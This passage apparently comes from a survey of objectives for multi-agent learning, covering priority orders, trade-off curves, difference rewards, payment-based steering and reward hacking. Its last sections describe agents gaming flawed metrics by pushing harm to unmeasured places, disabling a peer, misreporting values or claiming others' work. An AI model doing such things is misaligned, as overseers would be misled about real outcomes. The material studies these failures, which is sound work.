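These experiments had one agent. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) describes a plan to extend the method to teams by applying its rules to the joint policy. For example, a disaster-response team would first have to avoid harming people, then limit other damage, and only then maximise its success at putting out fires. Rosen aims to find weights large enough to make the best deterministic joint policy follow the priority order, but has not yet tested the team version.

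Priority orders are also used elsewhere. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) applies one to planned routes for a team. The method adds up each type of cost over all the agents before comparing plans, so the comparison does not depend on how the costs are divided among them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a priority order to train a language model with specialist models. Each answer goes to the specialist for its most important shortcoming, and the method adjusts any correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

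### Showing the trade-off curve

The designer can also keep the measures separate and look for the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. This is the set of joint behaviours that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The people responsible can then choose among these behaviours instead of guessing which weights will produce one they like.

Hayes and colleagues argue that keeping the measures separate also makes decisions easier to explain. If a robot trained on a single reward breaks a vase, the engineers may learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. Separate measures could show them that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. They can then ask whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight. If the owners change their minds about the vase,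 they can switch to another policy on the curve without retraining the robot.

The main difficulty is finding the curve. Trying every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs for two measures, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and still misses compromises like (4, 4). *LPPG-RL* (2025) adds that searching a detailed curve for the policy that fits a strict priority order becomes impractical as the number of measures grows. If the agents are self-interested, the curve may also include joint behaviours that they would abandon as soon as they could learn from their own rewards.

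Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on when the designer will know the right trade-off. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes cases where the trade-off is known before training from cases where it is unknown or people need to see the options first. If it is known, the designer can in principle merge the measures and, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes, then needs only one policy.

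### The reward hypothesis

The theoretical case for a single number comes from the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a designer's preferences must be like for this to be true. The preferences are between probability distributions over histories, and they must meet five conditions:

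- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which ranks higher.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
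- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee that each history h has a value u(h), and that the designer ranks options by their average value. But a value for a whole history is not yet a reward that an agent can receive step by step. The fifth condition provides this, because it lets the designer write

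u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t and γ(t) is its discount. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. The histories can consist of whatever the designer observes, including the actions of every agent, so the theorem can apply to a group.

However, many reasonable rankings break the conditions. Thresholds break both independence, as in the delivery example, and continuity. A strict priority order breaks only continuity. Ranking by the lowest expected payoff breaks independence, since it puts the coin toss for a single prize above both of its possible results. For a single learner with several rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that one reward can reproduce a ranking of all the learner's policies only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in trivial cases, this rules out thresholds,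 priority orders and the minimum.

Even a weighted sum can fail if the parties value the future differently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% per day. Always working is worth 3.00 in total, always playing is worth 1.00, and playing today but working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, but the same calculation applies every day, so it never starts working and ends up with 1.00. The problem disappears if both objectives have the same discount, or if the reward can depend on what the agent has already done.

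Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the conditions are requirements of rationality, and that the reversal in the delivery example is a good reason to avoid thresholds. This is a reasonable defence of independence in the delivery example, but it is less convincing for the coin toss, where many people would consider the preference for equal chances fair. Completeness is also a demanding condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can express only goals whose parts are all comparable. The theorem therefore supports using one number if the designer already has complete and consistent preferences of the right kind, but it does not provide those preferences.

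### What one number can track

Perolat and colleagues took the opposite position when they introduced their four measures for the orchard. They wrote that no single number can adequately track the state of a group with mixed motives, and they cited earlier work instead of proving this.

This claim is too strong when applied to ranking. A designer who cares only about total reward can rank every joint behaviour in the orchard with one number, and Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows for much more complicated preferences. The claim is much more convincing when applied to description. A Societal Stability Score of 0.25 could come from a peaceful but unproductive society or a productive but violent one. A designer might value the two equally but would need to do very different things to improve them.

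Training needs a rule for trade-offs because each update has to move the learners in some direction. Suppose a change in behaviour raises output by 3 and lowers peace by 1. Without a rule, nothing determines whether the algorithm should reinforce that change. The algorithm could accept only changes that make no measure worse, but it would then stop at the first point it reached on the trade-off curve, which might be a very bad compromise.

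The rule can be a priority order instead of a single number, but keeping rewards separate has drawbacks in a group. Vamplew and colleagues note that games with several separate payoffs per player may have no equilibrium, even when everyone knows how each player values those payoffs. Games with a single payoff per player and finitely many players and actions always have at least one equilibrium.

A single score is easier to justify if the designer already knows exactly which behaviour to aim for. Skalse and Abate show that, with one learner, for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it optimal. But learners in complex environments rarely reach the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they may learn instead.

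Evaluation often doesn't need a trade-off rule. The separate measures are enough to rank five of the six pairs of constitutions Kumar and colleagues tested. Only the choice between Claude's constitution and the helpful one requires a judgement about how much more conflict is acceptable for more output. Someone choosing between those two can make that judgement after seeing the results, whereas weights used in training also apply to situations nobody has thought about.

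## Giving each learner a reward that serves the global objective

Even when a designer has a complete global objective G, learners that pursue their own rewards may settle far below its maximum. The designer can measure this gap and can often narrow it by changing each agent's reward.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best joint behaviour. If agents have losses to minimise, it is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss that any joint behaviour achieves. A value of 1 means that self-interest costs the group nothing. (For rewards, the best total goes on top.)

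Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is a matter of degree. Players 1 and 2 choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and their losses are

ℓ₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and ℓ₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)².

Each player's first term is the loss from its own cooperation, and the second is the loss it suffers when the other cooperates too little. Player 1 cannot control x₂, so it does best by choosing x₁ = 0, and player 2 likewise chooses x₂ = 0. At this equilibrium, each loses 0 + 1 = 1, for a total of 2. If both choose ½, each loses ¼ + ¼ = ½, for a total of 1, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 2/1 = 2.

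Kwon and colleagues also give an example with four drivers who travel from S to E, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using that road. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. Two drivers choose each route, so everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Suppose the city builds a road from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver who switches from the A route to the new route S–A–B–E needs only 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. The new route is always the quickest for each driver, because the congestible roads take at most 40 minutes and the alternatives take 45. All four drivers therefore use it, and each takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, since an old route would now take 85. The new road has lengthened everyone's journey from 65 minutes to 80, which is known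 as Braess's paradox. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

The drivers could still manage 65 minutes by ignoring the new road, so a designer who judged the network by its best possible joint behaviour would see no harm in building the road. To compare road networks or reward schemes, the designer has to apply G to the behaviour each one leads to, which can be difficult. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out in *D3C* that computing the exact price of anarchy requires finding both the best joint behaviour and the worst equilibrium, which is impractical for most large games.

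### Three agents and three sites

The effect of different rewards is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose three agents each choose one of three sites to visit, worth 5, 3 and 2, and G is the total value of the sites that at least one agent visits. The best result is 10, with one agent at each site. The designer could use any of these rewards:

- **Full value:** each agent receives the value of its site.
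- **Equal split:** agents at the same site divide its value equally.
- **Shared reward:** every agent receives G.
- **Difference reward:** each agent receives G minus what G would be without that agent.

The table lists the rewards of agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Sites chosen | G | Full value | Equal split | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 5, 5** | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
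| **5, 5, 3** | 8 | 5, 5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 3 |
| **5, 2, 3** | 10 | 5, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 5, 2, 3 |

With full value, every agent goes to the best site whatever the others do, so G is only 5.

An equal split does better, because agent 3 gains by leaving the crowded site. But the agents then stop at G = 8. Visiting the last site would raise G by 2, but agent 2 would have to trade a reward of 2.5 for one of 2. The rewards add up to G in every row, so this property alone isn't enough to make the agents maximise G.

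With the shared reward, agent 2 gains 2 by moving to the last site. Whenever two agents are at the same site, one can raise G by moving to an empty site, so agents that do not randomise can settle only where G is 10.

The difference reward leads the agents to the same arrangement. When all three agents are at the best site, each receives 0, because removing any one would leave G unchanged. Agent 3 gains 3 by moving to the second site, and agent 2 then gains 2 by moving to the third. G increases by the same amount each time. An agent cannot affect what G would be without it, so any change in its behaviour changes its difference reward and G by the same amount.

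Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. Their version is simpler than the film's because it removes the agent from the record and recalculates G without predicting how the others would have behaved in its absence. If agent 1 disappeared from the last row, for example, agent 2 might move to the best site, but the calculation leaves agent 2 where it is. The designer therefore needs only G and a record of what happened.

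### Factoredness and learnability

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* defines two properties that a good individual reward should have. A system of rewards is **factored** if, whenever one agent changes its behaviour and the others do not, its reward rises exactly when G rises. In symbols, for all joint behaviours z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

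gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′),

where gᵢ is agent i's reward. In a factored system, an agent can never gain by lowering G. The shared and difference rewards are factored, but full value and the equal split are not.

The **learnability** of a reward is its sensitivity to the agent's own behaviour divided by its sensitivity to everyone else's. High learnability makes it easier for an agent to work out which of its actions increased its reward. Full value has infinite learnability because it depends only on the agent's own choice. The shared reward is much less learnable. For example, if agent 2 stays at the third site while agent 3 moves from the second site to the first, agent 2's shared reward drops from 10 to 7, while its difference reward stays at 2.

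The two properties conflict. A factored reward must be lower at a site that another agent has already covered, so it has to depend on what the others do, which makes it harder to learn from. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, state that, in general, rewards cannot be both factored and infinitely learnable for every agent. The designer can give up some alignment with G or accept some noise. The difference reward keeps the alignment and removes much of the noise.

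How much this helps depends on the size of the group. Suppose the other agents are still choosing sites at random. The number of trials an agent needs to tell good sites from bad ones grows with the variance of its reward. With three agents, the shared reward requires only about 1.4 times as many trials as the difference reward. But if ten such teams work in separate places and every agent receives the total across all teams, the shared reward requires about 15 times as many, because it also varies with the choices of the 27 agents on other teams, which don't affect the difference reward.

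### The bar problem

The 1999 experiments on these rewards used a version of the economist W. Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only when it is not crowded. Every week, each of 168 agents chose one of seven nights. A night with y visitors added y·e^(−y/6) to G, an amount that is highest at six visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. The bar could comfortably hold only a quarter of the agents in a week.

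The researchers compared three rewards: a shared reward, a difference reward, and an equal split of each night's value among the agents who came that night. They estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as the shared one. It also required less information, since each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night.

In typical runs after 2,000 weeks, the weekly value of G averaged 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the shared reward and 3.25 with the equal split. The equal split spread the agents evenly over the week, so every night was overcrowded. The shared reward eventually led to the best result, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long.

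In the best result, six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 all came on the seventh. This maximised G because G counted each night's total value, and ruining one night lost less value than any other way of protecting the other six. If the agents had been people, most of them would have spent every week in a packed bar. A difference reward makes learners better at raising G, whether or not the designer chose the right G.

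Tumer and Wolpert later tested a refined reward that compares G with its expected value if the agent's action were replaced by an average one, rather than if the agent were removed. Each agent had one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a combination, with the goal of making the errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those using the shared reward did worse than a simple search program, while those using the refined reward did better. With 1,000 agents, those using the refined reward outperformed the search program by a factor of up to twenty.

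### Difference rewards for language models

Researchers now use similar rewards for teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that a shared reward for the final answer can encourage free-riding, since a model receives the full reward for a correct answer even if it contributed nothing. The method compares the team's result with and without each model. If the team would have answered correctly without a model, that model gets no credit. This often improved results on mathematics problems when one model did the thinking and another the solving, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

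The bar's designers could recalculate G with simple arithmetic. For most other tasks, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains, finding out what would have happened requires running the task again or estimating the result with a model. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that rerunning is practical when the written record of a team's conversation contains everything that affects what happens next. The designer can go back to a point in the record, change a message and let the agents continue from there. This also captures the other agents' reactions, which Wolpert and Tumer's calculation left out, but it can take a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one such method, which assigns credit to individual messages, needs more computation as the length of the record and the number of messages grow.

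### What agents can achieve by sharing rewards

If the agents already have rewards of their own, a designer can have them share those rewards. In the two-player case, let aᵢⱼ be the fraction of player i's loss that player j bears. Player 1 then minimises a₁₁ℓ₁ + a₂₁ℓ₂ instead of ℓ₁. If the fractions of each player's loss add up to 1, the scheme is budget-balanced, meaning it redistributes losses without changing their total.

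Gemp and colleagues' method, D3C, lets agents adjust these fractions as they learn. Each agent tries a slightly different split for a while, and if its loss rises, it shifts its split in the opposite direction. In the network with the extra road, ordinary learners ended at the 80-minute equilibrium, while agents using D3C came close to the best average of 65 minutes. Gemp and colleagues cite a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no scheme can always combine the best total, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and equilibrium behaviour. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget and is designed to approximate the other three.

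D3C was designed to improve the agents' total. Kwon and colleagues asked which other global objectives reward-sharing can achieve, starting with their prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the designer wants the players to settle at some chosen pair (x₁, x₂). Minimising the shared losses gives

x₁ = a₂₁ / (a₁₁ + a₂₁) and x₂ = a₁₂ / (a₁₂ + a₂₂).

If every fraction is ½, both players choose ½, the cooperative point. With a balanced budget, x₁ and x₂ are both above ½ exactly when a₁₁ + a₂₂ is below 1. The players can therefore both end above ½, both below it or both exactly at it, but the designer cannot reach a target such as (0.2, 0.8), where one player cooperates a little and the other a lot. In simulations, D3C still came fairly close to targets just outside the reachable area.

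The designer can reach every target by discarding part of a player's loss, which economists call money burning. To reach (0.2, 0.8), the designer can split player 1's loss equally between the two players, assign each player one eighth of player 2's loss, and discard the remaining three quarters. This is easy if the losses are only training signals, but if they are real costs to the agents' owners, someone still has to pay the discarded part.

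Reward-sharing works much less well at the extremes of conflict and agreement. The zero-sum game with losses x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂, for example, has its equilibrium at (0, 0). Under a balanced budget, player 1's shared loss is (a₁₁ − a₂₁)x₁x₂ and player 2's is the negative of that. Sharing can weaken the conflict or swap the players' sides, but the game is still zero-sum. Kwon and colleagues prove that learners who follow the slope of their shared losses never move closer to the equilibrium. Without a balanced budget, fixed sharing fractions still fail, but fractions that change over time can work.

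When all agents have the same reward, sharing rewards has no effect, because any weighted average of identical rewards is that same reward. For example, a team trained only to maximise deliveries cannot become more careful by sharing its delivery rewards.

### Adding inequality to the objective

Kwon and colleagues also used D3C in the road network with four global objectives: low total commute time, low inequality between drivers, both together, and low carbon emissions. For emissions, they imagined one tree along each old route and two along the new one, where each tree offsets one car. Sending one driver along each old route and two along the new one eliminates emissions but raises the average journey time from 65 to 67.5 minutes.

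With three of the objectives, the drivers did best on the measure they were trained to improve. The exception was commute time. Over ten runs, drivers trained to reduce both commute time and inequality ended with shorter commutes than drivers trained to reduce commute time alone.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term helped the learners converge. This is plausible in their network because the best arrangement gives everyone the same 65-minute journey, so a penalty on unequal journeys discourages many of the worse arrangements. The penalty alone cannot distinguish the best arrangement from the 80-minute equilibrium, which also gives everyone the same journey time. In a network where the best total required some drivers to take longer than others, the same term could make commutes worse.

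A similar effect appeared in Cleanup, the game where apples grow only if some agents leave the field to remove waste. Seven agents using D3C with an objective that combined total reward and equality earned about as much in total as agents trained directly on total reward, and divided it much more equally. The D3C agents with this combined objective also did best on average with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained for equality alone shared rewards fairly evenly but harvested few apples. These results come from only three training runs per method.

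The version of G that best describes success may not be the best one to train on. For example, a designer who only wants short commutes may get them by training for something slightly different. The designer still has to compare results using the original objective, which is how the researchers noticed the improvement.

### Paying agents to change course

A designer who cannot rewrite the agents' rewards may still be able to add to them. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 1 each, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 0.7 if the other chooses stag and 0.6 if the other also chooses hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so learners may get stuck hunting hares.

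The designer can promise 0.7 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does, because it earns 1 instead of 0.7 if the other hunts stag, and 0.7 instead of 0.6 if not. Once both hunt stag, neither qualifies for the promised reward, so the designer doesn't have to provide it.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) extends this idea to a broad class of learners and games. A no-regret learner's average reward falls short of what its best single action would have earned by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over time. The paper proves that a designer can steer such learners to the best equilibrium with payments whose average per round also shrinks to zero.

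Payments can shrink in this way only because the target is already an equilibrium, so the agents have no reason to leave once they arrive. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium. Each player could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so the designer has to pay each of them slightly more than 2 in every round, indefinitely. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who decide whether to invest while a better-informed mediator sends them public signals. The paper proves that the mediator cannot reach some targets in such games with information alone, or with information and vanishing payments, and has to keep paying a constant amount per round to reach them.

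### Whether payments count as a cost

If payments continue indefinitely, the designer has to decide whether G includes them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) subtracts them, so the designer maximises its benefit minus what it pays. This can change which behaviour ranks first. Suppose the benefit is the players' total reward in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 and costs 4 in payments, which leaves 2, the same as mutual defection without payments. Paying one player 1 to cooperate while the other defects leaves 5 − 1 = 4, the highest of the three.

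The best plan by this measure is therefore to pay one player to accept exploitation. That player ends up with 1 per round and the other with 5, although the designer could toss a coin to decide which player is exploited. Subtracting the payments makes sense if the designer has limited funds and wants to keep them. If the payments only move money to people whose interests G already counts, subtracting them treats a transfer as a loss, and mutual cooperation should rank first.

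### Learning what the agents want

To set the right payments, the designer needs to know what the agents would gain by behaving differently. Zhang and colleagues show how to learn this by experiment. With one agent, the designer repeatedly lowers the payment for the actions the agent uses and raises it for the others. The average payments end up cancelling the agent's preferences, so if one action is worth 0.3 more to the agent than another, its average payment is 0.3 lower. With several agents, the designer pays all but one of them to follow instructions, studies the remaining one, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions.

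The method reveals only differences in value between an agent's own actions, but the designer needs nothing more to steer the agents. The main drawback is the number of rounds required. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the number of rounds also grows with the number of joint actions. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, or more than a million. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns all the preferences, the rounds needed grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of joint actions.

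*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines learning and steering for games with several stages, where the designer sees only what actually happened in each round. The designer must know the rules, the probabilities of chance events and its own objective, but not the agents' preferences. It uses some rounds to test those preferences. In the others, it recommends actions and pays agents who follow the recommendations, paying much more to those who follow when someone else does not.

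In a simulated stag hunt, the players began following recommendations almost at once. The recommendations improved more slowly, as the designer's algorithm learned that both players should hunt stag.

This work guarantees that the average payment vanishes, but only slowly. Over T rounds, ignoring slowly growing factors, the bound on the average payment falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/8). Halving it takes 256 times as many rounds, by which time the bound on total spending is 128 times as high. The designer must also promise large payments. With two players and a million rounds, the algorithm's settings call for a payment of about 90 to an agent that follows its recommendation when the other does not, although no outcome of the game itself is worth more than 1. The designer has to make this promise believable, even if it rarely has to pay.

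The proofs also assume that each agent learns separately for each context the designer announces, such as "testing" or "steering", and resumes where it left off when that context returns. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an important problem for future work. Their benchmark is the best equilibrium of the original game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so vanishing payments would not help.

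All these methods require the authority to change what agents receive. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) examines what an ordinary participant can do without it. In some games, a player who knows the learners' payoffs and learning rule can, through its own play alone, move them to any mixture of actions that gives every action some probability. With one learner, the player needs a strategy that uses all its actions and leaves the learner indifferent between its own, such as choosing each move a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors. It can then nudge the learner in any direction by departing slightly from that strategy, provided that its actions affect the learner's payoffs in enough different ways. The researchers warn that a firm could use this influence to push rivals' pricing algorithms towards prices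 that suit the firm.

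## How a score can rise while behaviour gets worse

Difference rewards and payments lead learners towards whatever function the designer has specified. If that function is a metric that only approximates G, better learning can raise the metric while G falls. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. It can happen without intent to deceive, because a learner has only its reward to learn from and repeats whatever raised it.

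### Hackable and unhackable metrics

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a metric M hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that M and G rank in opposite orders:

M(π) > M(π′) but G(π) < G(π′).

The metric is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering G. An unhackable metric can still give two policies the same score when they differ in G, so some improvements in G may not raise it.

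Their example of a cleaning robot extends easily to a group. Suppose three robots are each responsible for one room, and each either cleans it or does nothing. G is the number of clean rooms. One metric counts only the attic and the bedroom, and another counts only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | G | Two-room metric | Attic metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attic** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
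| **Bedroom** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Kitchen** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Attic and bedroom** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Attic and kitchen** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bedroom and kitchen** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **All three** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two-room metric is unhackable in this table because no row scores higher than another on the metric but lower on G. The attic metric is hackable because it scores "attic" higher than "bedroom and kitchen" (1 to 0), while G scores it lower (1 to 2).

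Whether leaving out details is harmful also depends on the numbers. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a metric that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same metric is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The two-room metric also becomes hackable once the robots can randomise. Suppose they clean all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise clean nothing. On average, the metric is 0.8 and G is 1.2. If they switch to cleaning only the attic every time, the metric rises to 1 and G falls to 1.

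Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If every policy is available, including randomised ones, a metric is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as G does, or if either function gives every policy the same score. The proof works by comparing a policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies. Cleaning only the attic is as good as a 1/2 chance of cleaning everything by the two-room metric, but only as good as a 1/3 chance by G. If the chance is between 1/3 and 1/2, the metric therefore ranks cleaning only the attic above the gamble, while G ranks it below.

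Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the metric, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not help. The exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in the set lead to different behaviour, there is a useful unhackable metric that differs from G, though it may not be the designer's metric. Many learners also keep some randomness to explore, so the exception does not apply to them.

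Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. A metric for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover that policy. So learners could game a hackable metric, but they may not.

A merged score can be hackable even if all its parts are accurate. In the earlier example, three joint behaviours scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for output and peace. Adding the two scores gives totals of 10, 10 and 8, which puts the compromise last. If G ranks the compromise first, the summed score is hackable, however precisely the designer measures output and peace. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore treats hacking as a property of the merged reward, not of any single component.

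### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
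- **Extremal:** the usual relationship fails at extreme values, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure correctly.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the metric without the usual effect on the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores.
- **Adversarial:** other agents exploit the metric for their own ends, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

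The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes the regressional version as the easiest to deal with. Suppose M equals G plus a random error, where G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A joint behaviour that scores 4 then has an expected G of 2. Expected G is only half the score, but it still rises as the score rises.

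*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large values of G, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A designer who picks the highest-scoring of a million simulated joint behaviours could then be choosing one that scores well mostly because of measurement error.

### Failures that need more than one agent

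A single learner can cause all of the problems above, apart from the adversarial kind. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five that arise from interactions between agents:

- **Accidental steering:** agents jointly push a system further than any of them expected. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions may each take a modest catch and together cause the whole stock to collapse.
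- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Researchers whose projects would all be useful may spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** one agent exploits weaknesses in another's model of the world. A trader can make a series of purchases that leads other traders' algorithms to buy, and then profit from the higher price.
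- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. Sellers can post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from posting real ones.
- **Goal co-option:** an agent tampers directly with another's reward, data or output, for example by changing the labels on its training data.

Accidental steering can happen even when all the agents share a goal. In one of Manheim's models, each agent controls one quantity and uses it as its metric. The value of the shared goal is a constant plus the total of these quantities up to a threshold, and the constant minus the total beyond it. Suppose the constant is 20, the threshold is 10, and five agents each raise their own quantity from 2 to 3. Every agent's metric rises by half, but the total goes from 10 to 15, so the value of the shared goal drops from 30 to 5. No agent can see the others' quantities, so none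 has any warning of the drop.

Even very simple agents can steer each other this way. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that interacted until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

### How a group can raise its score

Agents can raise a score by moving harm to where nobody measures it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways because monitoring every road would cost too much. A traffic controller can then improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets. In the orchard, total reward likewise did not reflect the fall in peace.

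A group can also raise its average score by changing which agents are counted. Suppose four agents have returns of 8, 8, 8 and 2, which average 6.5. If the first three disable the fourth, the average over active agents rises to 8, although the total falls from 26 to 24.

| Measure | Before | After, active agents only | After, all four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| **Average** | 6.5 | 8 | 6 |
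| **Minimum** | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **Equality** | 0.83 | 1 | 0.75 |

If the designer leaves out the missing agent, every measure but the total improves. Even the minimum, which is meant to protect the worst-off agent, rises from 2 to 8. If the designer keeps the agent in the calculation with a return of 0, all four measures get worse.

Using the total avoids this problem but creates another if agents can copy themselves. Replacing the four agents with ten that receive 3 each would raise the total from 26 to 30 but lower the average from 6.5 to 3.

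A group's average score can rise when one member is sacrificed, even if that member still counts in the average. Pan and colleagues simulated a highway where a controlled car had to merge from a side road, and used average speed as the metric. Some controllers learned to stop the car before it merged, so that the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. Suppose eleven cars would all travel at 20 metres per second if the car merged. If it stops instead and the other ten travel at 25, the average rises to 22.7. However long the stopped car's passengers wait, it doesn't lower the average speed any further, but the average journey time keeps growing.

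If the metric rewards equality, agents can also raise the score by lowering the payoffs of the best-off, as the examples with the Gini coefficient showed. This may be the easiest option to learn, because helping the fourth agent might take skills that nobody in the group has, while the other three can reach perfect equality by throwing away 6 each. Adding the average to the score does not necessarily prevent this. If the score is the average plus 30 times equality, it rises from 31.3 to 32 when everyone ends up with 2. A weighted average of the mean and the minimum doesn't have this weakness, because destroying someone's payoff cannot raise either one.

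Agents can misreport their interests when the metric depends on their reports. Shilov and colleagues mention electricity customers who declare how much power they need. Suppose a charging slot is worth 4 to one agent's owner and 6 to another's, and the designer gives it to the agent that reports the higher value. If the first agent learns to report 9, measured welfare rises from 6 to 9 while actual welfare falls from 6 to 4.

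The most profitable lie depends on the welfare function. A sum encourages agents to exaggerate their gains, and a minimum encourages them to appear badly off. With a product, inflating all of one's gains by the same factor has no effect, but an agent can benefit by claiming that it has less to lose if cooperation fails.

Agents may also claim credit for others' work. Suppose three agents each finish four tasks an hour, and the metric adds up the tasks each agent reports as its own. If one agent stops working and claims six of the eight tasks the other two finish and report, the metric rises from 12 to 14 while the number of finished tasks falls from 12 to 8. Counting each task only once would correct the total, but the wrong agent might still get the reward. Even a difference reward may not help, because the designer calculates it from the false record of who did what.

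### Whether more capable learners make this worse

Pan and colleagues tested how capability affects gaming by training agents on nine flawed metrics in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks. With five of the nine metrics, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. On the highway, the car merged when its network was small but stopped when it was larger. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this change.

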